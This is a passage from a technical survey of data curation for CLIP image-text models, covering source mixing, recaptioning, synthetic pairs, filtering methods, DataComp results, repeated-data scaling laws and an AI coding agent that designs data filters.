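In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of CLIP model on each of six sources, using 5 to 15 million pairs from each. The sources were Flickr, Common Crawl (through LAION), CC12M, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and 350 hand-picked forums on Reddit. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit gave the most robustness on ObjectNet, while on ImageNetV2 the models from all six sources were about equally robust. Wikipedia, whose pages are carefully edited, did not generally beat sources with little filtering.

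When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, its effective robustness was between those of models trained on either source alone, rather than combining the strengths of both. Using all 30 million pairs did not change it. As they changed the proportions of the two sources, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

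They show how this can happen in a simple model with two classes and a linear classifier. Each source $A$ or $B$ teaches the classifier a direction, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, that separates the classes. Training on $n_A$ examples from one and $n_B$ from the other gives, apart from noise, the average direction

$$\bar\theta = \frac{n_A\theta_A + n_B\theta_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

Accuracy on a test set depends on the angle between $\bar\theta$ and the direction that separates the classes in that test set. After a standard transformation of the accuracies, a model's results on sketches and photographs lie on a line through the origin with slope

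$$\frac{\rho_{\text{sketch}}\,\cos(\theta_{\text{sketch}}, \bar\theta)}{\rho_{\text{photo}}\,\cos(\theta_{\text{photo}}, \bar\theta)}$$

where each $\rho$ measures how cleanly the classes separate in that test set. Suppose that the two test directions are at right angles and equally clean. The slope is then the tangent of the angle between $\bar\theta$ and the photograph direction. A source at 20 degrees gives a slope of 0.36 and a source at 40 degrees gives 0.84. If the two directions have the same length, an equal mixture lies at 30 degrees and gives 0.58, so adding the first source makes the second less robust.

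Real encoders are not linear, so the argument for dilution rests mainly on the experiments. Adding a weaker source may dilute effective robustness and still raise accuracy on sketches, because the model improves at everything. Developers should therefore test each source separately, on several kinds of images, before deciding how much of it to use. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of models trained on the separate sources gives about the same effective robustness as training one model on the mixture, so developers can predict the effect of mixing without training on the mixture itself.

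### Drawings in the training data

CLIP may succeed on sketches simply because web data contains the test sketches or very similar pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data to as much as 69% on those with a near-copy.

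To see how much this mattered, they took a deduplicated LAION set of 200 million pairs, added ImageNet's training photographs, and removed every image $x$ that was closer to some test sketch $t$ than any ImageNet photograph $z$ was:

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between image embeddings from a CLIP model. The rule removed 8.3 million images. After retraining, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to get about 14%. They concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of the data.

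But the rule left many drawings in place. Removing sketches that resemble a test sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of other animals, from which a model can learn how lines on white paper correspond to real things. Several of the same researchers returned to the problem a year later. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers that could sort the whole set. At least 6.4% of the images that had survived the earlier pruning were renditions. They then built a set of 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and trained CLIP on it and on other sets of the same size:

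| Training set (57 million pairs) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half. After the researchers removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray drawings from the other tests, the drop was larger, from 39.6% to 17.8%. The gap stayed about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, which suggests that adding more photographs alone would not close it. So the 2023 result holds for near-copies, but its broader conclusion does not, since CLIP is good at sketches largely because it has seen many of them.

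In the table, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions did not lower accuracy on natural test images and nearly doubled accuracy on renditions. The random LAION sample did equally well with an estimated 8 to 14% renditions, plus many ambiguous images, so the first few million drawings probably provide most of the benefit. In further tests, models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, so some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to drawings.

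### Searching for missing concepts

Curators can also supplement web archives with data from other sources. The DataComp benchmark has a separate track, Bring Your Own Data, in which participants may train on any source that does not overlap with the tests. Gadre and colleagues filtered CommonPool by CLIP score, then added existing public datasets. The 109 million added pairs, less than 1% of the size of the pool, raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 1.2 percentage points. This gain is small next to the 6.9 points from filtering, but ImageNet consists largely of things that a web archive already covers. Outside sources should matter more for concepts that the archive lacks.

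In *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*, Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025) listed concepts, then searched for images of each. The list came mainly from Wikidata, a public database that records facts as links between entries, such as "dog is a subclass of pet". They chose 21 broad categories, including animals, plants, food and buildings, and followed the links down to everything below them. For living things they also followed the biological classification and added nouns from WordNet. They dropped entries that few Wikimedia pages link to and used a language model to drop those that cannot be seen, which left 135,000 concepts.

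Language models then combined the more popular concepts with attributes to produce searches such as "wolf in the snow" and "porous rock". The researchers sent 416,000 queries to image search engines, mostly Bing, and collected the alt-text from the page behind each result. After they removed duplicates and copies of test images, the dataset, EntityNet, had 33 million images. The searches cost about $10,000. During training, each image appeared with its alt-text half of the time, and otherwise with the search query or a name or description from the database.

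They compared the results with DataComp-1B, using the same small encoder (ViT-B/32). The iNaturalist 2019 test asks for the species in a photograph, out of 1,010:

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet, living things | ImageNet, other classes | iNaturalist 2019 | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-1B | 69.2% | 71.2% | 69.1% | 16.7% | 54.0% |
| EntityNet | 61.5% | 68.5% | 57.9% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
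| EntityNet without living things | 39.2% | 17.5% | 56.1% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
| EntityNet, living things only | 36.0% | 68.5% | 15.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| DataComp-1B, then EntityNet | 69.5% | 73.6% | 67.8% | 41.5% | 50.8% |

EntityNet more than doubled the accuracy on species with about a fortieth of the images and less than a twentieth of the training compute. Even a model with a far larger encoder, trained on five billion filtered pairs, reached only 31.4%. A larger general dataset evidently doesn't make up for most species being rare in its source.

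The middle rows are the most direct evidence that the source determines what a model can learn. When Ging and colleagues left out the part of EntityNet collected for living things, accuracy on species fell to 1.7%, while accuracy on ImageNet's other classes fell by less than two points. Accuracy on ImageNet's living things was still 17.5%, probably because some animals happen to appear in pictures of something else.

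EntityNet also has gaps. The researchers set the search engines to return colour photographs, and they blame this for the model's lower accuracy on paintings and sketches, which fits the results on renditions. Queries for single concepts also tend to return tidy pictures of one object, so the model learned less about complex scenes and did much worse at retrieval. Continuing the training of a DataComp-1B model on EntityNet, as in the last row, kept its ImageNet accuracy and taught it to recognise the species, but lowered its retrieval score by about three points. For most purposes, this is a better use of a targeted source than training on it alone.

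The choice of images accounts for most of the improvement in species recognition. A model trained on EntityNet's images with only alt-text still reached 36.4% on iNaturalist 2019. Training with only the queries and database entries gave 35.4%, but retrieval fell from 37.2% to 13.5%. These short labels were enough for identifying species but much too little for matching images to sentences.

### What rewritten captions add and lose

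Recaptioning changes the text but not the images. Suppose a photograph of an aircraft has the alt-text "Airbus A310, Hamburg 2009". A captioning model might produce "a white passenger jet taxiing on a wet runway under a grey sky". The new caption adds the colour, action and weather, which the alt-text didn't mention. It drops the aircraft type and the city, which the model often cannot reliably identify from the image.

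Web captions rarely include the details that captioning models add. In 10 million DataComp-1B captions, Zhao and colleagues found 1,216 that mention a man and a mirror, but only 19 of these contain "sitting" or "standing". Of 219 captions that mention a bear and a river, two contain "inside" or "outside". A captioning model can supply such details for every image, but it can also get them wrong.

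The Airbus caption could keep its name if the captioning model also read the alt-text. *HQ-CLIP* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 147 million pairs. GPT-4o first rewrote 10,000 captions, with instructions to use the alt-text as a reference and to trust the image where the two disagreed. Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was then trained to do the same and run on the whole set. The new descriptions were about four times as long as the originals. In a smaller trial, training on captions written with the alt-text gave 40.2% on ImageNet, against 39.1% for captions written without it, so the alt-text contained useful information that the captioning model did not get from the image.

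Wei and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten captions, using 14.7 million pairs that a filtering model had already selected:

| Share of rewritten captions | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 28.6% | 36.8% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| 50% | 40.9% | 35.7% | 39.8% |
| 75% | 40.2% | 37.3% | 39.9% |
| 100% | 35.3% | 33.7% | 36.9% |

A mixture of web and rewritten captions beat either kind alone on all three measures. Replacing every web caption improved retrieval but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.3 points. Zhao and colleagues report the same drop from full replacement in their own experiments and in an earlier project that recaptioned DataComp-1B.

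Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the uniformity of captions written by one model, which leaves a text encoder trained only on them less prepared for other wording, including short test prompts. Lost names are a second likely cause, though these experiments do not isolate their effect. The log-linear relation between frequency and accuracy gives a rough estimate of its size. Suppose accuracy on the Airbus A310 rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in pairs, and every rewritten caption omits the name. If 75% of the captions are rewritten, the name appears a quarter as often, which lowers accuracy by $10 \log_{10} 4 \approx 6$ points. If all are rewritten, the name never appears, so the model cannot learn to match a prompt that uses it to images of the aircraft. Either loss would barely change an average over many tests.

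A third cause is the contrastive loss, which provides little further training signal once the model can tell a caption from the others in its batch. A long description offers many ways to do that. The words "wet runway" may be enough to pick out the jet, so the model can achieve a low loss without learning what kind of jet it is. Wei and colleagues compared training on full descriptions with training on short pieces drawn from them at random. The full descriptions gave the lowest loss and the worst ImageNet accuracy, while the random pieces gave the highest loss and the best accuracy. An experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that human-written text can have the same effect. Replacing the Flickr text of their ImageNet photographs with "a photo of a" and the class name raised CLIP's accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%. Adding the same words before the Flickr text raised it to only 34.7%.

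One remedy is to make the image encoder account for every word. Zhao and colleagues added a second loss, for which the encoder has to predict the words or word pieces in the caption directly from the image. A word $c$ that occurs in $\text{df}(c)$ of the dataset's $|D|$ captions gets the weight

$$w_c = \log \frac{|D|}{1 + \text{df}(c)}$$

before the weights in each caption are scaled to add up to one. With 1.3 billion captions, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of 16.4, and a word found in half of them gets 0.7. A rare name therefore counts for much more than "white" or "photo", provided that the caption still contains it. With ordinary web captions, the extra loss raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.5% to 63.5% for a small model, and from 79.0% to 80.0% for a large one trained on 25 times as many examples.

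The benefit of mixing may also shrink as the dataset grows. With 147 million pairs, adding rewritten captions lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.0 point and raised retrieval by 5.4 points. Wei and colleagues reversed the ImageNet loss by also training the model to choose the true description over subtly wrong ones and to predict short tags such as "dog". The tags restore the plain category names that long descriptions tend to obscure. At this scale, rewritten captions alone mainly improve retrieval, so a developer who wants accurate classification needs to keep or restore the category names.

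### Fully synthetic pairs

Researchers can also generate the images. SynthCLIP trained a CLIP model from scratch on captions from a language model and pictures that Stable Diffusion made from them. In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) argue that using a single generator is a weakness, because a model can learn that generator's textures and other artefacts instead of the subject. Their captions start from MetaCLIP's list of concepts, with balanced sampling to limit the common ones. Four generators then draw each caption. Two older versions of Stable Diffusion produce varied but flawed pictures, while two newer generators follow the caption more closely but produce less variety. The four pictures share a subject, so the model should learn to rely on it.

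A language model also changes one aspect of each caption, such as replacing an Oreo with a chocolate chip cookie, and the generators produce images of the altered version. During training, the encoders have to distinguish the original and altered versions. This addresses a weakness of web data, where such close alternatives rarely appear in the same batch.

Brusini and colleagues limited the training set to 500,000 images, so using four images per caption left only 125,000 captions. PolyGen still did 19% better than SynthCLIP on a combined measure of classification and retrieval. That gain reflects the whole method, including the altered captions and a schedule for introducing them. The experiment is also tiny by web standards, and models trained only on synthetic pairs still do worse than models trained on real ones.

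Synthetic pairs also inherit the gaps in the generator's training data, which for Stable Diffusion was LAION-2B. If a developer requests ten thousand pictures of a gate valve, many may show some other valve, but all will be captioned "gate valve".

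## Filtering pairs with a trained model

Images on web pages often come with text that doesn't describe them, and nobody can check billions of pairs by hand. Most builders of open datasets therefore use a trained model to filter the pairs. They usually choose a CLIP model, because it has already been trained contrastively to score matching pairs above mismatched ones.

### The CLIP-score filter

In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe how they filtered LAION's first large dataset. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of alt-text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, and removed duplicates. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to compute an embedding for each remaining image and alt-text, and kept a pair only if its CLIP score, the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, was at least 0.3. They chose this cut-off by looking at examples. For the larger successor,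 described in *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English captions, which gave LAION-2B. They used 0.26 for all other captions, which they scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. Filtering by CLIP score removed about 90% of 50 billion images.

A cut-off is specific to the model that computes the scores. *Who's in and who's out?* reports that the top 30% of CommonPool starts at 0.281 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model and at 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. LAION used the smaller model because OpenAI had not yet released the larger one. LAION-2B's filter combines a cut-off of 0.28 with a requirement that captions be in English. It keeps only about 10% of CommonPool, so the English requirement removes roughly two thirds of the pairs that pass the cut-off.

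A low score can mean that the caption is wrong, or that the scoring model's training data had too few examples of the subject. Suppose a pool has 10,000 correct pairs for beagles and 100 for gate valves, and the scoring model was trained on almost no images of gate valves. It might keep 80% of the beagle pairs and 20% of the gate valve pairs, which leaves 8,000 and 20. Beagle pairs were 100 times as common as gate valve pairs before filtering and are now 400 times as common. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in pairs, the filter lowers the next model's accuracy by about 1 point on beagles and 7 on gate valves. If that model later filters data, it will probably drop an even larger share of the gate valve pairs.

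Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* that OpenAI's CLIP is weak on subjects that became common after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. Filtering a dataset with CLIP is therefore likely to remove good pairs about recent events. The same problem affects languages and groups of people that the scoring model handles less well. CLIP also gives high scores to pictures that simply have their caption printed on them. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset inherits CLIP's flaws and biases, and that a small scoring model may let through unrelated pairs and discard good ones.

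A model trained on the filtered pairs can still be more accurate than the model that filtered them. The filtering model only selects pairs, and the new model learns from the pairs themselves, with as much compute as its developer can afford.

### DataComp's filtering track

Gadre and colleagues designed the DataComp benchmark to compare filters under equal conditions. Participants in its filtering track all start with the same pool of image-caption pairs and submit only a list of the pairs to train on. The training code, model and number of training steps are fixed. The trained model is then tested, without further training, on 38 classification and retrieval tasks, and the results are averaged.

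The track has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. The number of training examples, counting repeats, always equals the size of the pool. One run takes 4 hours on a single GPU at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 GPUs at the largest.

Gadre and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments of their own. These are their results at the largest scale:

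| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LAION-2B's filter | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score (ViT-L/14) | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

Two controls support the conclusion that the choice of pairs caused these gains. First, accuracy never rose as random subsets got smaller, so a smaller dataset is no advantage in itself. Second, at the second-largest scale, a model trained on CommonPool pairs selected with LAION's filter reached 55.3% on ImageNet, against 55.7% for a model trained on the same number of pairs from LAION-2B. The two pools are evidently about equally good after the same filtering.

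LAION's filter was best for retrieval, although it was the weakest of the three on ImageNet. This is probably because the retrieval tests use English sentences and LAION's filter requires English captions, while the plain CLIP-score filter does not. Results at the second-largest scale support this explanation. A filter that used no CLIP model, only simple rules requiring English captions of a minimum length and images of a reasonable size and shape, scored 48.0% on retrieval at that scale. The CLIP-score filter scored 46.6%, even though it was six points better on ImageNet.

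The filter in the last row, which produced DataComp-1B, defines quality partly by similarity to a benchmark's images. Gadre and colleagues took the pairs with English captions of sufficient length and sorted their images into 100,000 groups of similar embeddings. They then found the group nearest to each ImageNet training image and kept only the pairs in those groups. The competition's rules forbid using test images but allow using the tests' training images and class names, so a filter may search for "triceratops", an ImageNet class.

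ImageNet and six altered versions of it are among the 38 tests, so this filter has an advantage on the benchmark that it may not have elsewhere. At the largest scale, the similarity rule added 2.8 points on ImageNet and 0.9 on a group of 13 more varied tasks. At the 128-million scale, it added 2.4 points on ImageNet and nothing to the average. The model trained on DataComp-1B also did well on the rare species and aircraft in Let It Wag, so the rule has not obviously hurt rare concepts in general. But a concept that doesn't look like anything in ImageNet can lose all its pairs, and the loss would not affect the scores unless one of the 38 tests included that concept.

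### Data filtering networks

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that a better CLIP model is often not a better data filter. They used many published CLIP models to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, trained a new model on each filtered set, and measured the new model's accuracy on ImageNet. The filtering model's accuracy did not predict the new model's accuracy. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's models even though its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower.

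A filtering model's usefulness depended on how clean its own training data was. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC12M, a strictly selected dataset, and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' own accuracy on ImageNet declined steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped sharply as soon as a small share of the data was unfiltered. The datasets they selected were then only slightly better than unfiltered data.

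Classification and filtering use the scores differently, which may explain the contrast. A model classifies a photograph correctly if it scores the right class name above the other names. A filter compares scores from different photographs against a single cut-off. A model trained on raw shop pages may learn to give "free shipping" a high score with any product photograph. This doesn't affect a classification test where "free shipping" is not one of the answers, but a filter using these scores would keep every product photograph captioned "free shipping".

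Fang and colleagues call a model trained to select data in this way a data filtering network. They also tried other kinds of model, such as a classifier that judges from the image alone whether a pair comes from CC12M or from the raw web. A model trained on the data chosen by the best such classifier scored 21.8% on ImageNet, compared with 28.9% when the filter was a CLIP model trained on the same CC12M pairs and 17.6% without a filter. Checking whether image and text agree evidently works better than checking whether the image looks like it came from a clean dataset.

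The best filter in "Data Filtering Networks" is a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32). It was initialized with OpenAI's weights, trained on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified, and then fine-tuned on the training sets of ImageNet and two captioning benchmarks, MS COCO and Flickr30k. The top 15% of CommonPool, as ranked by this filter, became the dataset DFN-2B. At DataComp's largest scale, a model trained on DFN-2B scored 81.4% on ImageNet, 64.9% on retrieval and 66.9% on average, beating every filter in the table above on all three measures. This model was much larger and far more accurate than the filter, which confirms that a filter's own accuracy does not limit the accuracy of models trained on the data it selects.

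The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. A model trained on those pairs and web data selected by OpenAI's CLIP reached only 77.4% on ImageNet, and adding the pairs to DFN-2B barely changed performance. The 357 million pairs are private, but a filter trained on three public datasets also did slightly better than OpenAI's CLIP at the two scales Fang and colleagues tested.

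When a filter is fine-tuned on benchmark data, it is again unclear what it selects for. Fang and colleagues compared mid-sized models trained on data the filter chose before and after this fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.2%, while the average over all tests fell from 61.2% to 60.9%. The fine-tuned filter selected for more than similarity to ImageNet's style, since models trained on its data also improved on sketches, renditions and objects at odd angles. Adding ImageNet's own photographs to the training data did not bring these wider improvements.

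Later work has narrowed the claim that a model's accuracy and filtering ability are unrelated. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared versions of one model saved at different points in its training and found that the more accurate versions were also better filters. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which accuracy and filtering ability were strongly correlated across five filters trained on data from the same source. A developer who already has clean data can therefore expect longer training to improve the filter. Accuracy is a poor guide to filtering ability when the candidate models were trained on data of different quality, as published CLIP models usually were.

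### Strict filters and repeated data

DataComp fixes the amount of training at each scale, so it cannot show whether the best filter for a short run is also the best for a long one. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, used DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and varied the length of training from 32 million to 640 million examples. LAION's filter left about 12.8 million pairs. After 128 million examples, a model trained on these pairs scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tests than one trained on the whole pool, but beyond about 450 million examples it scored lower. By then it had seen each pair about 35 times, while the model trained on the whole pool had seen each pair three or four times.

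The best strictness for a plain CLIP-score filter changed in the same way. At 32 million examples, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order reversed.

To predict where such reversals happen, Goyal and colleagues start from a standard formula for the error $y$ of a model after $n$ training examples:

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

Here $d$ is the error that no amount of training removes, $a$ is a scale factor, and $b$ is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. The further $b$ is below zero, the faster the error falls. They ranked the pairs by CLIP score after masking any text in the image, a method called T-MARS. They then divided the pool into tenths and fitted the formula to models trained on each of the best four. The best tenth had $b = -0.18$ and the fourth-best had $b = -0.10$.

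They then assume that data loses its usefulness exponentially as the model sees it again. After $k$ earlier passes, the exponent is

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of passes after which it has halved. If one pass covers $m$ pairs, the model has seen $2m$ examples after the second pass, $3m$ after the third and so on, and the error after $k$ passes is

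$$y_k = d + a\,m^{b_1} \cdot 2^{b_2} \cdot \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{b_3} \cdots \left(\tfrac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k}$$

Suppose that $\tau$ is 4 for the best tenth. The exponent then weakens with each pass:

| Pass over the best tenth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

The second pass over the best tenth doubles the number of examples and multiplies the removable part of the error by $2^{-0.15} \approx 0.90$, a cut of 10%. The fifth pass cuts it by only 2.0%. Fresh pairs from the fourth tenth, with an exponent of −0.10, would cut it by 2.2%, so they are now the better choice despite their lower quality. The fitted curves cross at about the same point, with the best tenth less useful after four passes than the fourth tenth was when new.

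For a mixture of $p$ equally large groups, Goyal and colleagues average the exponents and multiply each half-life by $p$. The half-life grows because contrastive training compares pairs with one another, so a dataset twice as large offers four times as many comparisons. These rules let them predict results for mixtures they had not trained a model on. For ImageNet, they predicted that a developer should keep the top 10% of this pool for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

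Those thresholds apply to one pool and one batch size. Goyal and colleagues do not know whether the fitted values would hold for a pool 100 times larger, where they expect the reversal could come later because of the extra comparisons. The general pattern also appears at larger scales. After 13 billion training examples, a large encoder trained on LAION-2B scored only 0.3 points higher on ImageNet than the same encoder trained on LAION-400M. After 34 billion, Schuhmann and colleagues found a gap of 1.5 points (75.4% against 73.9%). By then, a model trained on the smaller set has seen each pair about 85 times.

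Repetition also affects rare concepts in a way that the averages don't show. If a strict filter leaves 20 image-caption pairs showing gate valves, a long training run will repeat them dozens of times. A looser filter would let in more wrong captions, but also more pictures of valves.

### Training a filter on deliberately bad captions

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, trained a filter called UniFilter on examples of both good and bad captions. They took 40,000 varied images from DataComp and had Claude 3 Sonnet write captions at four levels of quality. The worst captions had nothing to do with the image, the next had serious errors, the third had a single wrong detail, and the best were accurate and detailed. They then trained a small multimodal language model to predict the level, from 0 to 3. UniFilter can score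 about 130 pairs per second, roughly as fast as the CLIP filter they compared it with.

They tested UniFilter on DataComp's 128-million pool and reran the older filters on the same images:

| Filter | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 25.5% | 23.1% | 31.5% |
| Data filtering network, top 15% | 34.4% | 25.9% | 34.5% |
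| UniFilter, top 30% | 29.8% | 27.9% | 34.3% |

UniFilter is clearly better than the CLIP score on all three measures. It ties with the data filtering network on average, but each filter does better on tasks that resemble its training data. The data filtering network was fine-tuned on ImageNet and scores higher on it. UniFilter scores higher on retrieval, which DataComp measures largely with MS COCO and Flickr. Its examples of good captions were long descriptions, including 4,000 human-written ones from those two collections. A filter that rewards detail could also undervalue a short, correct caption such as "gate valve", which a model needs to learn the object's name.

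The ranking changes again when the data is used to train a chat model that reads images. UniFilter's selection beat the data filtering network's on all five question-answering tests, averaging 31.3% against 28.7%. Training on every pair that either filter chose produced the best CLIP model, with a DataComp average of 35.0%, so each filter had discarded some pairs worth keeping.

### Filtering without an outside model

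All these filters bring in knowledge from elsewhere, either from OpenAI's undisclosed data or from a clean dataset. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra data that trained the filter. In June 2026, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested a method, Self-Filtering, in which a model selects its own training data. It works in a loop:

1. Train a CLIP model from scratch on the whole pool for a fixed number of steps.
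2. Use that model to compute the CLIP score of every pair in the pool.
3. Double the weight of the top 30%, and leave the rest in.
4. Continue training the same model on the new mixture, then return to step 2.

After the reweighting, the top 30% of pairs supply about 46% of the training examples. The other pairs stay because a model gives low scores both to wrong captions and to correct ones it has not yet learned to understand, so it cannot reliably separate them. If the model learns to recognize gate valves, the valve pairs can move into the top group in a later round, whereas a one-off filter would already have removed them.

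The researchers used DataComp's smallest pool and trained for eight times the usual length, with three runs per method:

| Training data | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 9.0% ± 0.1 | 19.0% ± 1.1 |
| Only the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% ± 0.2 | 17.3% ± 0.9 |
| Whole pool, with that 30% given extra weight | 9.8% ± 0.0 | 19.6% ± 1.1 |
| Self-Filtering, top 30% | 9.6% ± 0.1 | 19.2% ± 1.1 |
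| New model trained on Self-Filtering's final mixture | 9.9% ± 0.1 | 19.7% ± 0.9 |

The improvement over the whole pool is small. On ImageNet it is larger than the variation between runs, but on the average of 38 tests it is well within that variation. The standard filter raised the average from 13.5% to 15.8% in a run of normal length, but did worse than no filter in the longer run. There the model saw each selected pair about 30 times, and the work on repeated data would predict a loss. Giving the selected pairs extra weight, without discarding the others, avoided the loss.

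In a separate experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four models in succession from scratch, each after the first on the 30% of pairs ranked highest by the previous model. The average score rose from 13.5% to 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6%, so a model with no outside knowledge came close to OpenAI's CLIP as a filter. But one model trained on the whole pool for as long as the four together reached 18.4%. Training a filter from scratch therefore wastes compute if the developer uses it only once. The extra compute was negligible for Fang and colleagues, whose filter took less than a fiftieth of the total used for training.

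### An AI agent that designs filters

Human researchers designed every filter described so far by proposing a rule, training a model, checking the scores and revising the rule. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this process to AI coding agents. An agent can inspect the pool, write a selection script and submit the chosen data. A fixed program then trains a model on the data and returns the model's score on each test, which the agent uses to revise its script.

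Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, had ten attempts per session to select training data from DataComp's smallest pool. Training on its selections gave an average score of 16.6% on the 38 tests, compared with 14.7% for the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score and 13.4% for the whole pool. Two selection methods developed for text data did no better than the whole pool.

The agent's score is the best of its ten attempts, measured on the same tests whose results guided it. Given the variation between runs, picking the best of ten that differed only by chance would add about half a point, so chance does not explain most of the agent's 1.9-point advantage over the CLIP score. The agent may still have adapted its selection to these 38 tests, and checking that would require new ones.

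Most of the study was about a different task, choosing 10,000 examples for fine-tuning a chat model. On that task, the agents mostly changed how much data came from each source and rarely tried a new kind of method. When Kang and colleagues required the agent to adapt a published method at every step, the share of attempts that used a new kind of method rose from 27% to 67%, and the best score rose from 34.0 to 34.9. Advice and reading lists without this requirement did not improve the best score.

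Compute currently limits how far the approach can go. Ten attempts take about 40 GPU-hours of training at DataComp's smallest scale, but would take over 400,000 at the largest. A developer would have to run the agent on a small pool and hope that its filter also suits a large one. Filter rankings at different scales correlate at 0.71 to 0.90, but with important exceptions. DataComp's winning filter at the largest scale scored 14.4% at the smallest, below the 17.3% for the plain CLIP score. UniFilter and Self-Filtering may also not suit larger pools, since their developers used only the two smallest pools when testing them on CLIP training.

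### Dead links

DataComp distributes links, so its pools shrink as websites remove their images. By June 2024, Wang and colleagues could download only 99.6 million of the 128 million images in the second-smallest pool, a loss of 22.3%. They therefore reran the older filters, and their results can be set beside the originals:

| Filter | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, rerun | Average, original | Average, rerun |
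|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 16.6% | 25.8% | 25.7% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% | 25.5% | 32.8% | 31.5% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and similar to ImageNet | 29.7% | 25.5% | 32.8% | 29.7% |
| Data filtering network | 37.1% | 34.4% | 37.3% | 34.5% |

The average without a filter barely changed, while the averages with the three filters fell by 1.3 to 3.1 points. The two filters based on CLIP scores tied on average in 2023, but the simpler one now leads by 1.8 points. With images missing, strict filters leave fewer pairs, so training must repeat them more often, but this is probably only part of the explanation. The missing images may not be a random sample, and small differences in how the teams applied the filters could also matter.

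Results from the smallest pool vary in the same way. For the top 30% by CLIP score, Gadre and colleagues reported an average of 17.3%, Nicolicioiu and colleagues 15.8% with 11.5 million of the 12.8 million images, and Kang and colleagues 14.7%. Their figures for the whole pool were all between 13.2% and 13.5%. The AI agent's 16.6% is therefore a clear improvement on the baseline in its own study but lower than the same baseline in the original study.

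Comparisons between filters are reliable only when one team has run them all on the same images. Fang and colleagues published a score of 37.3% for their filter, three points above UniFilter's 34.3%. On the images that Wang and colleagues could still download, the two filters' scores differ by 0.2 points.

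## Balancing the data across concepts

A filter is applied to each image-caption pair separately. If a pool has a million good pairs for phone cases and a few hundred for gate valves, all of them can pass, and the model will still be trained mostly on phone cases. Balancing sets the number of pairs to keep for each concept based on how many the pool has. OpenAI balanced the data for its first CLIP model but described the procedure in only a few sentences, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from an attempt to reproduce it.

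### OpenAI's queries and MetaCLIP's word list

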